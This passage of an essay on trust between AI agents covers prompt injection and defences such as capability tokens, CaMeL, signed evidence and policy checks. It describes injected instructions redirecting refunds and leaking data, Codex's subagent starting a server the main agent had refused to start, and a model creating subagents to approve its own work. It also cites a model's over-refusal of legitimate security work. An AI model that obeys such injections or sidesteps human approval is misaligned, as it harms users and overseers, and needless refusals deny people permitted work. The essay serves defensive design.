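The constitution's other safeguard is that trust in a principal has limits. Askell and colleagues compare an operator to an employer whom a new employee trusts, but not unconditionally, and they want Claude to give instructions less benefit of the doubt the more harmful they could be. A subagent can summarize a file without asking why, but it should require a much better reason before giving outsiders access to a computer.

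They also treat requests for more caution differently from requests for less. Suppose the operator allows Claude to curse, but the user's message includes a request not to, supposedly from the operator. Claude can comply, because it would do the same if the user had asked. If the request were instead to unlock something, Claude should give it only as much trust as it gives the user, unless it can verify that the request came from the operator.

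By the same reasoning, the payments agent can hold a single refund at the support agent's request without checking. But some requests that sound cautious are harmful. An instruction to hold all refunds until further notice would keep hundreds of honest customers waiting. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that, under a researcher's influence, emailed another agent to make it shut down. The payments agent should readily accept a cautious request only when complying would do little harm and be easy to undo.

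### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that each policy in it, and each instruction the model receives, has an authority level. When two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the one with higher authority. Developers and users can change many defaults, such as tone, but can't override a smaller set of hard rules.

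The explanation lists OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions but doesn't rank messages from other agents. In practice, the receiving agent is likely to give another agent's request the same authority as a user's whenever the harness presents it as a user message.

OpenAI's guidance to its models on side effects is also useful whoever sent the request. The model should avoid irreversible actions where it can, keep its actions in proportion to the goal, and avoid unpleasant surprises. It has to balance this against finishing the job quickly and well.

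OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much to leave to the model's judgment. OpenAI wants explicit rules because they make behaviour predictable and give people something specific to debate. Anthropic generally prefers judgment, and its ranking of principals is not strict. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate, and that they make most sense where errors would do serious harm. This supports giving a payments agent fixed rules for large or unusual payments and letting it use judgment on the rest.

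### Is the guidance enough?

*Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* criticizes the constitution because it "doesn't really consider inter-agent and inter-model communication". The piece presents recommendations from about 15 AI safety staff and fellows who met to discuss the constitution the evening after Anthropic published it.

Taken literally, this remark is too harsh, since the constitution does assign roles to orchestrators, subagents and other parties' agents. It also comes from a passage about whether other companies' models might deserve moral consideration, so security was probably not the main concern. But the critics have a point about the lack of detail. Askell and colleagues leave ambiguous roles to Claude's discernment and expect to provide more guidance on systems with several agents.

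One commenter replied that Claude should be able to work out unusual cases from the spirit of the document. One of the critics agreed that Claude generalizes quite well, but said it was unclear how much the constitution contributes to this, and that filling a few gaps would have little downside. The critic's answer is more persuasive, because the models in Anthropic's group experiments tended not to act on what they understood about unreliable sources unless prompted.

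Both companies also warn that their models don't always behave as described. OpenAI tries to describe the behaviour it wants up to about three months in the future, so its current models may not yet match the description.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a test in which another model probed Sonnet 5 in about 2,900 sessions and a third model scored the results. One score measures how readily Sonnet 5 treats a claim of permission it can't verify as verified, and then does something it would otherwise decline. These scores are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, so a developer who switches models should test this again.

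### A procedure for the payments agent

The published guidance and the failures in earlier sections suggest the following procedure for an agent that receives a request from a peer:

1. Identify the sender's role.
2. Ask whether the request falls within the task that the agent's principal set.
3. Trace where the request, and each important detail in it, began.
4. Treat a relayed approval as a report that somebody approved.
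5. Confirm the request in proportion to the harm it could do and how hard that harm would be to undo.

None of the experiments described so far tested these steps together, so the case for them rests on the failures each one would address.

#### Role and task

The shop runs the payments agent and wrote its refund policy, so the shop is its operator. The support agent sends it requests for work, which puts the support agent roughly in the position of a user. The payments agent should normally act on those requests, but the support agent can't change the shop's policy. Askell and colleagues set a similar limit for people, under which an operator can give users extra trust but never more than the operator has. If the courier company's agent asked for a refund, it would have no authority over the payments agent, which should treat the message only as information that the courier wants a refund.

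Next, the payments agent compares the request with its task. The shop has told it to refund customers for broken goods, using the card they paid with. A $480 refund for a broken item fits that task, but sending the money to a different card doesn't, so that part needs approval from someone who can make exceptions. The same comparison would have stopped the finance subagent from paying an invoice when the user had asked only for a summary of the inbox.

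A subagent can make this comparison only if it knows what the user asked for. Often it starts with only the orchestrator's version of the job. The harness could attach the user's unedited request to every task the orchestrator delegates. The subagent might then notice that "summarize these invoices" has turned into "pay this invoice".

Some bad requests pass this test. When the support agent exaggerates breakage to close complaints faster, it asks for the kind of refund the payments agent was set up to make.

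#### Origin

Parts of the same request can come from different sources. The order number and the price may come from the shop's records, while the new card number appears only in the customer's email. Whoever wrote the email is then the one asking for the change of card, even though the support agent signed the request. A customer is entitled to ask for a refund to the original card, so the payments agent can consider that part as usual.

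The payments agent could ask the support agent where it got the card number, though the answer would be another claim from the same source. It might expose a simple mix-up between two orders, but it would not expose the hidden paragraph. A support agent that mistook that paragraph for shop policy would sincerely say the number came from shop policy.

If no independent record shows where a detail came from, the payments agent can assume it came from the least trusted source the support agent reads, which here is a stranger's email. This would not stop ordinary refunds, because a stranger who bought a kettle may claim a refund if it is broken, and the payments agent can confirm the purchase in the shop's records. The assumption mainly affects requests that need more authority than a customer has.

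### Approvals that arrive second-hand

Suppose the support agent adds that the manager has approved the new card. Its signature shows that it made this report, not that the manager approved anything. The report could be wrong even if the support agent is honest. The claim may have come from the customer's email. The manager may have approved a $48 refund but not the new card. Or the manager may have given approval on condition that the kettle came back first, and a summary dropped the condition, as hedges disappeared almost at once in Ghafouri and Ferrara's telephone game.

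The payments agent should look for the manager's approval itself, which could be an entry in a system that only managers can write to, or a recent message, signed by the manager, that names the order, the amount and the card. If neither exists, the payments agent can ask the manager, using contact details the shop already holds instead of any that came with the request. Doug and Mira got this wrong in *Agents of Chaos* when they checked a warning about a stolen account by writing to that account.

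A claim does not become more trustworthy when more agents repeat it. If the support agent tells an orchestrator that the manager approved a refund, and the orchestrator tells the payments agent, the support agent and the orchestrator have signed the claim, but the manager has not. Passing on an approval also cannot increase the amount it covers. If the manager may approve refunds of up to $1,000, the approval cannot cover $5,000, however many agents relay it.

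The payments agent also has to consider who appointed the approver. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes took shortcuts around human approval, for example by creating subagents to approve its own work. This was rare overall, but slightly more common than in more capable Claude models. A subagent's approval could carry a valid signature, but it would be worth little more than the request, because the agent that wanted the approval would have written the subagent's instructions.

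The payments agent should still treat a relayed approval as some evidence that the manager agreed, since most such reports will probably be true. For a $20 refund, that may be all the evidence it needs.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a request is bad, *L* the loss if the payments agent acts on a bad one, and *c* the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. The check is worth making when:

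*pL* > *c*

In the earlier example, 10 of the 1,000 requests the support agent signed were bad, so *p* is 1%. Suppose a fully reliable check costs $1.

| Refund | Expected loss without a check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.20 | Pay |
| $100 | $1.00 | Either |
| $480 | $4.80 | Check |
| $5,000 | $50.00 | Check |

The 1% is an average, and the payments agent often has more information about a particular request. In the same example, 19 of the 1,000 requests were for refunds to a card other than the one the customer had paid with, and 9 of those were bad. For a refund to a new card, *p* is 47%, and even a $20 refund has an expected loss of about $9.50. Only one of the 981 requests for refunds to the original card was bad, so a $480 refund to that card has an expected loss of $0.49 and can go through.

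If all 1,000 refunds were for $480, the shop would lose $4,800 a month if it checked only the signature. Checking every request would cost $1,000. Checking only the 19 with a new card would cost $19 and let one bad refund through, for a total of $499. The shop does best by comparing the cards automatically, which costs almost nothing, and keeping the $1 check for requests that look unusual. Order 7731 is one of these requests, with an expected loss of about $227 if the shop doesn't check it.

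#### Refunds that the shop can take back

Suppose the shop holds each refund for a day and cancels 80% of the bad ones in that time. The expected loss on an average $480 request falls from $4.80 to $0.96, so the $1 check is no longer worth making. A delay can replace a check, as long as somebody or something is looking for bad refunds during the delay.

An agent can often choose a reversible version of an action, as OpenAI advises. If a peer asks it to delete a folder of old customer records, it can move the folder to an archive and delete it a month later, so it doesn't have to decide immediately whether the request was honest. This is especially useful when nobody can reasonably estimate the loss. Expected loss is also a poor guide when a single bad payment could ruin a shop, because the shop wouldn't survive long enough for later gains to offset the loss.

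#### Checks that make mistakes

Real checks miss some bad requests and hold up some good ones. If a check catches a share *d* of bad requests and wrongly delays a share *f* of proper ones, at a cost of *B* each, it is worth making when:

*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fB*

Suppose the check catches 90% of bad requests and delays 1% of proper ones, and each annoyed customer costs the shop $15. With *p* at 1% and *c* at $1, the check pays for itself on refunds above about $128, compared with $100 for a perfect check. The value of *d* matters most. If the check consists only of asking the support agent whether it is sure, *d* may be close to zero when an email has deceived the agent, and then hardly any refund is large enough to justify asking.

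#### Attackers who learn the limit

An attacker who learns that the shop doesn't check refunds under $100 can split $5,000 into 51 refunds of about $98. The payments agent should therefore apply its limit both to each request and to the total for a customer, an order or a sending agent over some period.

Attackers may also switch to small refunds, which would raise *p* for the requests that nobody examines. If *p* reaches 5%, even a $20 refund is borderline. The shop can watch for this by checking a random sample of small refunds. If 300 randomly chosen refunds are all proper, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Without such a check, the 1% is only a guess. Waiting for complaints isn't a good substitute, because a customer who received money by mistake has little reason to report it.

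The shop should do these calculations in advance rather than leave them to the payments agent while it reads a persuasive message. A peer could talk the agent into a lower estimate of *p*, which is one reason to have software outside the model enforce the limits.

### The case for trusting authenticated peers

Companies use several agents so that people don't have to supervise every step. Suppose an orchestrator handed out 200 tasks a day and each subagent asked a person to confirm its task. At two minutes per question, answering would take that person 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, which is nearly a full-time job, and they would probably start approving tasks without reading them.

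Caution also has drawbacks when no person is involved. Askell and colleagues say that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and they want Claude to follow an operator's reasonable instructions without demanding reasons, as an employee would. Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 5 as a coding agent suggest that extra caution can make a model less useful. Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious requests, up from 76.6% for Sonnet 4.6, but its success rate on legitimate security-related requests was 91.6%, down from 97.3%. Anthropic's staff also found Sonnet 5 oversensitive to suspected prompt injection. The test requests came from simulated users, not peer agents, but a subagent with the same habit might reject genuine instructions from its orchestrator.

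The argument for trust is strongest in a closed system, where one operator runs every agent and the software has verified the orchestrator's identity. The orchestrator has usually read the user's request, while the subagent has seen only part of the job, so a subagent that second-guesses its instructions will often be wrong because it knows less. If both agents have the same tools, a refusal may also achieve little, since a compromised orchestrator could do the damage itself.

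This argument is right for ordinary tasks, and the cost rule supports it. If only one in 10,000 of the orchestrator's requests is bad and a check costs $1, checking makes sense only when the possible loss exceeds $10,000. Requests to summarize a report, run some tests or reformat a table rarely risk close to that much, so a subagent should do them without checking.

A system under one operator is often less closed than it looks. Google ran both agents in its repository, and Codex handed work to its own subagent, yet in both cases the malicious instruction came from text that an outsider had written. For this argument, a system is closed only if outsiders can't get text to any agent that gives instructions, including through files, web pages and saved notes.

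Better models reduce this danger but don't remove it. In one test, Anthropic ran an automated attacker against Sonnet 5 after it had improved its prompt injections by practising on earlier models. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.31% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 7 of the 40. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success to gain control of an orchestrator that every subagent obeys.

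The Codex attack also weakens the point about shared tools. The subagent started a server that the main agent had refused to start, so the subagent's refusal would have mattered even though it had no powers that the main agent lacked. The receiving agent's judgment matters more when it has extra powers, as the payments agent does. If the payments agent obeyed every signed request, the shop would gain little from denying the support agent direct access to money.

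The cost rule can also fail when bad requests arrive together, because it relies on an average. An orchestrator might send 500 payment requests a day, all of them proper on 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day, an attacker controls the orchestrator and every request is bad. On average, 0.1% of requests are bad, so if a check costs $1, the rule lets every payment under $1,000 through unchecked. The attacker can therefore take almost $500,000 on the bad day.

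Checking every request would prevent this but cost $500 a day. The company could instead check one request in 50 at random, for about $10 a day, and stop accepting the orchestrator's requests as soon as one fails. On the bad day, about 49 bad payments would get through on average before the first failed check, losing the company about $49,000. The listener in Anthropic's experiment also detected the lying scout through its repeated bad reports, but only because it had other reports to compare them with. Here the random checks provide that comparison, and the subagents can still obey the orchestrator without question on the other 98% of requests.

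## How permission checks outside the model limit the damage

The payments agent may follow a careful procedure until a persuasive message leads it to skip a step. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, therefore assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes. By their standard, a well-governed system still keeps the agent within the authority explicitly delegated to it, makes a stolen credential useless elsewhere, and records who did what.

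If the shop's payments agent tried to send the whole account balance to a thief, a payment service that rejects any refund larger than the order would stop the transfer, whereas a warning in the agent's instructions would not. The service enforces the limit with ordinary code, which the wording of an email can't influence.

### What common frameworks leave out

Dantuluri and Sundi considered four attacks: misusing an agent's legitimate authority, replaying a stolen token, gaining permissions the task doesn't need, and taking over a subagent that has too much authority. They compared the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, with the authorization rules in the MCP specification.

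None of the three frameworks stopped any of the attacks by default. MCP gives partial protection against stolen tokens, because each token works on only one named server, but it doesn't narrow an agent's authority when that agent delegates work to another. Dantuluri and Sundi ran the attacks only in LangGraph, with a script in place of the model. They inspected the code or the specification for the other two. None of the frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so the finding is that developers have to add one.

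Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication. All 119 tested servers that used OAuth had at least one authentication flaw.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program between agents and tools that checks a token before every call. It blocked all four attacks and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In simulated delegations, a compromised subagent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed on one broad credential. The average depends on how small the researchers made each task, so the useful result is that the damage stays limited to the task as the system grows.

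The broker still depends on the system that identifies each running program. A stolen token worked when an attacker could present another program's identity. The researchers haven't tested the broker with a live model or measured its effect on completed tasks. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

### Capability tokens for a refund

A capability token is an unforgeable grant of one specific permission. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, issue a new one for each tool call. In the shop, their system would handle order 7731 like this:

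1. The payments agent proposes a $480 refund to the new card and states a purpose, such as "refund for broken goods".
2. A policy engine outside the model checks that the policy allows this purpose, that the agent has completed any required earlier step, and that protected details come from trusted sources.
3. If every check passes, the engine signs a token for this action and session. It might last 30 seconds and allow one call.
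4. A gateway checks the token and passes the call to the payment tool.

The refund fails at step 2 if the shop has marked the card number as a protected detail, because the new number appears only in a customer's email. A refund to the card in the shop's order record would pass. Checking the stated purpose gives weaker protection, because a compromised model can supply any purpose on the list.

An agent can delegate a token to another agent, but only with attenuation. If the first token allows action *a* on resource *r*, with *b* calls, expiry time *e* and *d* further delegations, the second must satisfy:

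*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

The payments agent could therefore pass on permission for one refund, but the receiving agent couldn't increase it to two refunds or extend how long it lasts. These conditions compare each new token only with the one it came from, so a gateway would also have to count calls across the whole chain. Otherwise, an agent allowed one refund might pass that permission to each of three subagents, which could then make three refunds in total.

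Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
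| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

The falls in the last column are rough estimates because they come from single runs and amount to only three to seven tasks each. Some of the remaining attacks only aimed to make the model write something, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used a detail that the policy didn't protect or a source that it hadn't labelled as untrusted.

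These collections test single agents. There is much less evidence on delegation, though AgentCap blocked all nine scripted attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session. The protection also depends on whoever writes the policy. If the shop labels the support agent's messages as trusted, the attacker's card number passes the check.

#### Limiting the purpose and the destination

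*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) puts more limits into each grant, including what kinds of data an agent may move, for what purpose, and to which destinations. The shop could grant permission to refund order 7731 only to the original card. If the customer withdrew the complaint, the shop could revoke that grant and every grant derived from it. A payments agent that reached the refund in its queue an hour later would no longer have permission to issue it.

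The researchers first tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, against 45 attacks each. Qwen proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and Llama in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions. In longer conversations with Qwen, DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacks that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9, and the agents still completed all 45 ordinary tasks.

All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor of this kind can't prevent such leaks. It checks who is acting, the purpose, the type of data and its destination, but not the content. If it allows a harmless comment, it must also allow one containing a secret whenever the two match on everything it checks.

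In a scripted version of the test, a monitor that checked message content and blocked any message containing the secret stopped every leak. But it let agents complete only 20% of ordinary tasks, because most required sending that information to someone entitled to it.

DelegateGuard also enforces bad policies. When the researchers added one convenient outside destination to the grants, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. The shop might not notice this mistake until money was missing. When they defined the purpose too broadly, the monitor blocked all 45 ordinary tasks, which the shop would notice within an hour.

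### Following untrusted data

AgentCap checks where a few protected details came from. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, applies the idea to everything an agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the agent's work between two models. A planning model sees only trusted instructions and writes a short program. A second model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Other software runs the program, records which values depend on which sources, and can check a policy before each tool call.

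In the shop, the support agent's planning model would write a program that opens the email, uses the second model to extract the order number and the complaint, looks up the order and requests a refund. The hidden paragraph might make the second model return the wrong order number, but it couldn't add a step that emails the customer list to a stranger, because the planning model wrote the steps without seeing the paragraph.

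This protection can fail when one CaMeL agent writes to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three on GPT-5.2 and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the orchestrator treated the text as untrusted data. But the orchestrator then put its summary into a request to a notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted instructions and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

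Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. The notification agent's planning model would receive the instruction "send this summary to Julie" but not the summary itself. On the researchers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Despite the low benchmark rate, separate protection failed against an attack designed to exploit the gap between agents. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

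The researchers ran all of this without any policies on the values that go into tool calls. Without them, the system guarantees only that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan. If the plan already includes a refund to the card mentioned in the request, the attacker only needs to supply the card number. To prevent this, the shop would have to add a rule that the number must come from its own records.

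Fides, another system, expresses such rules as labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the test for a tool call with label ℓ and arguments with labels ℓᵢ:

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *i*

Here π_f and πᵢ are the least trusted labels that the policy accepts, and ⊑ means "at least as trusted as". If the policy requires a trusted card number, the check rejects a number from an email, however the model treats it. The paper on Fides, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also gives an email's sender address and body separate labels. A mail server can authenticate the address, so it can have a trusted label while the body has an untrusted one.

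Other systems track influence across more of an agent's work. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), SafeFlow carries risk labels through a graph of tasks, messages, tool calls and agents' saved state. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive details of a tool call.

#### When everything becomes untrusted

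Labels that mark content as untrusted tend to spread. Once an agent with memory has read an untrusted email, a cautious system marks everything that agent later writes as untrusted, along with every agent that reads its writing. Because the support agent reads strangers' emails all day, a rule against acting on untrusted requests would soon block every refund.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured this spread in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulation without language models. Their labels marked sensitive data, but labels for untrusted data can spread by the same rule. Each task involved 20 tool calls and five agents with tools. When 4 of the 20 calls introduced a restrictive label, sending everything through an orchestrator raised the share of restricted calls by about 5 percentage points compared with letting the agents communicate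 directly, because the orchestrator picked up labels and passed them on.

Spreading the work over more agents reduced the problem, as did limiting the sensitive tools to a few of them. But more agents mean more channels to watch. Five agents that can all write to one another have 10 channels, and twenty have 190. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a better layout can't prevent the loss by itself, so systems also need a safe way to remove labels. In the shop, software could compare the card in the request with the one in the order record and mark the card as trusted if they match.

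### Messages that carry their own evidence

Tracking shows where a claim came from but not whether the event behind it happened. Ghosh (2026) proposes in *PCM* that agents attach evidence they can't write themselves. A separate service, called the signer, keeps the signing keys and records agents' tool calls and people's approvals in a log that agents can't edit.

Suppose the support agent claims that the manager approved a refund of up to $500 on order 7731:

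1. The support agent asks the signer for the relevant log records and attaches them to its message.
2. The signer signs the message under the support agent's identity.
3. The payments agent's software checks the signatures, and checks mathematically that the records belong to the log.
4. It then checks that the manager approved this refund, and marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed.

Step 4 is harder than it looks, because agents name their own tool calls. An agent could ask someone to approve the reading of a file, name that call "refund-approved", and then cite the genuine approval as support for a refund. An early version of PCM accepted this. In tests, Ghosh also found a version in which a receiver could accept approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one. PCM now links each approval to the exact action and details that the person saw.

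Ghosh tested 712 false messages and compared PCM with models of existing protocols, built from their specifications.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond plain A2A | 712 |
| A signature from the sender's own key, with protection against replays | 682 |
| Signed payment mandates (AP2) | 504 |
| Those signatures and mandates, plus receipts from a public log | 365 |
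| PCM | 10 |

The second row is the clearest measurement of what a sender's signature does not guarantee. However, Ghosh designed both PCM and the test, and chose which kinds of lie to include.

All ten lies that PCM accepted used true but outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing result from a software test that had since failed. In the other five, someone had overwritten a file after the evidence was recorded. Because the sender chooses which records to attach, those records can show that something happened but can't rule out a later change.

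PCM proved 76 of 78 honest claims, short of Ghosh's target of 99%. It rejected the other two because a website had returned an error page, which PCM wrongly treated as a failure to reach the site. Checking a message took about a millisecond, though the sender may wait about a second for the log to update. Ghosh didn't measure how many whole tasks agents completed. The system depends on an honest signer, since a compromised signer could invent both records and approvals.

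PCM can currently express four types of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that an agent reached a host, and that an agent wrote a file. It can't express "The kettle arrived broken", and no log of the support agent's tool calls could prove that claim.

### Did signing stop 91% of attacks?

One result seems to contradict the idea that signatures do little against a fooled agent. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Paul and Nandy (2026) added signatures and provenance records to messages in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. The rate of injection between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%.

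They tested 14 attacks with 50 different texts each, and found very different effects depending on how the attack arrived.

| How the attack arrived | Instructions to the agents only | Signing and provenance added | All four defences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs, such as documents | 43% | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 28% | 18% | 3.4% |

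(The other three defences were filters on messages, limits on each agent's tools, and a monitor for unusual communication.)

The 91% applies only to the third row. Across all the attacks in the table, signing and provenance reduced the success rate from about 31% to 21%, or by a third. They made no difference to attacks that arrive through a tool output, as the hidden paragraph in the refund story does.

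Paul and Nandy never tested signing and provenance separately, but their figures put some limits on the split. The third row averages four attacks:

- instructions in another agent's reply, which succeeded 36% of the time;
- replies long enough to push the receiver's own instructions out of view, 28%;
- replies formatted like system messages, 34%;
- requests that draw in agents outside the planned chain, 26%.

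They credit signatures with preventing all of these except the overlong replies. If signing had stopped the other three completely and left overlong replies at 28%, the average would be 28 ÷ 4 = 7%. The reported figure is 2.8%, so something else, perhaps the provenance records, must account for at least 4.2 of the 28.2 points. On this reading, signing contributed at most 24 points, or 85% of the reduction.

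Signing may also have contributed nothing. In Paul and Nandy's threat model, the attacker controls text that an agent reads but not the agent itself. A fooled agent would still sign its messages, so only provenance could reveal the problem. Signing would have helped if the researchers had inserted the attacker's messages into the channel without a key. They don't explain how they delivered the messages, but their reasoning that injected instructions "cannot forge valid signatures" fits a test of this kind. They describe a rule for setting aside unsigned messages but none for rejecting a signed message because of its origin.

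The result is therefore good evidence that the package stopped the messages tested, but weak evidence about messages signed by a fooled agent. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and the attack texts weren't adapted to the new defences. The small percentages are also approximate, since the last column averages 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks, but the paper gives 4.2%.

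### What happens when the reviewer fails

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) separated a signature from a permission check in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*. Their system had a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that approved or rejected actions, and an executor that carried them out on a database of emails. They ran 36 safe tasks and 24 unsafe ones through it three times.

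One attack replaced the validator with a routine that forged an approval every time. Without further checks, the executor carried out every unsafe action. When each action also required a signed token for the specific task and a separate policy check, the executor carried out all of the safe actions and none of the unsafe ones, even though the validator still failed every time.

They next tried each check alone against an attacker who had the signing key. The token alone let every unsafe action through, as having no defence did, while the policy check alone blocked them all. This comparison comes from a single run of the 60 tasks. A token can still stop an attacker who has no key.

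A second attack led the validator to reject safe tasks, a problem that permission checks can't fix. The researchers planted a fake approval in a document, which made the validator, running on a Gemma 4 model, stricter. It approved no unsafe tasks but rejected 49% of the safe ones. Adding an agent that deleted claims of prior approval before they reached the validator reduced that rejection rate to 7%. The validator then approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped them.

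The tasks were easy for the policy to classify. A version that the researchers wrote by hand, using only the action and the data involved, matched the correct label on all 60 tasks. A rule could therefore recognize every unsafe task without knowing why anyone had asked for it.

### A permitted refund for a false reason

Suppose the shop's payment service allows one refund per order, up to the price paid, and only to the original card unless a manager approves a different card. In the earlier example, the service would stop the nine bad requests that asked for a new card.

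The tenth bad request asks for a refund to the original card for a kettle that works. The token permits it, the card number comes from the shop's records, and any approval in the log is genuine, but the reason given for the refund is false. A rule that the reason must come from a trusted source would also block honest customers, because they are usually the only ones who know what was in the box. A support agent that exaggerates breakage to close complaints would get its refunds through too.

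Permissions can still limit the damage from a false reason. If 200 recent orders averaging $60 are eligible, a completely compromised support agent can issue at most $12,000 in refunds, and each refund goes to the customer who paid, so a thief who bought nothing receives no money. A limit of $2,000 a day would give the shop time to notice.

To reduce the loss further, the shop needs evidence about the kettle itself, such as a damage report from the courier or the return of the broken item. That evidence often has to come from another company.

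### When the other agent belongs to another company

Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organization governs all the agents, several organizations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the first, the shop can issue every token, label every document and revoke any permission. Once the courier's agent joins in, the shop can no longer do all of this, so each mechanism protects it less.

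The shop can still give the courier's agent a capability token to read one delivery address and have its gateway refuse everything else. But the shop can't see which of the courier's other agents then receive the address, and revoking the token won't erase their copies. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave secure delegation between independently run systems to future work.

The shop also can't check how the courier labels its data, so it should treat text from the courier's agent as untrusted even when the signature is valid. It could do this with multi-CaMeL's data channel, which would let the payments agent use a damage report without reading it as an instruction.

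PCM allows a receiver to trust several signers, but permission granted under one signer can't authorize a message signed by another, because two companies may use the same name for different agents. A courier that runs its own signer has a conflict of interest. The log protects the shop if someone fools the courier's agent, but much less if the courier itself wants to hide damaged parcels. Outside witnesses can countersign the log to make it harder to show different histories to different customers, though they don't check whether the first entry was true.

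Payment mandates are meant to carry authority between companies. Under AP2, a payment protocol for agents, a signed mandate records who authorized a purchase, the limits on it and when the authorization expires. In Ghosh's comparison, AP2 caught 69 of 90 lies about delegated authority. It let through all 450 lies about tests, websites and files because mandates don't cover such facts. Version 0.2 also doesn't let one agent delegate to another.

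Reid and colleagues conclude that as agents cross these boundaries, the controls shift from individual organizations to shared rules and public infrastructure. For the shop and the courier, those rules would need to settle who runs the log, how quickly each side must stop accepting a revoked permission, and who pays when a signed damage report turns out to be false.

### What official guidance asks for

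Paul and Nandy note that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language-model applications. Safin and colleagues point to another OWASP entry, "excessive agency", which means giving an agent more abilities or permissions than it needs. To avoid this, the shop would keep the payment tool away from the support agent and limit what the payments agent can do with it.

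OWASP released a separate top ten for agents in December 2025 and an updated report on agent security and governance in June 2026. Dantuluri and Sundi describe these as catalogues of risks and frameworks for governance, which companies still have to turn into working controls.

Dantuluri and Sundi adopt the general approach of NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), under which a request isn't automatically trusted because it comes from inside an organization's network. That advice predates today's agents but fits the shop's support agent well.

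Existing technical standards cover most of the features these checks need. Some record who delegated authority to whom, some let a holder narrow a token's permissions, and others tie a token to one program. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, no standard yet combines these features so that each delegation produces a short-lived token with narrower permissions that only the receiving agent can use, with software outside the model enforcing those limits. A company that wants all of this has to combine the standards itself.

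The Australian government commissioned Reid and colleagues' framework but hasn't adopted it as policy. Companies using it would identify which of the three situations they are in, match their controls to that situation, and then decide whether to deploy the agents at all.
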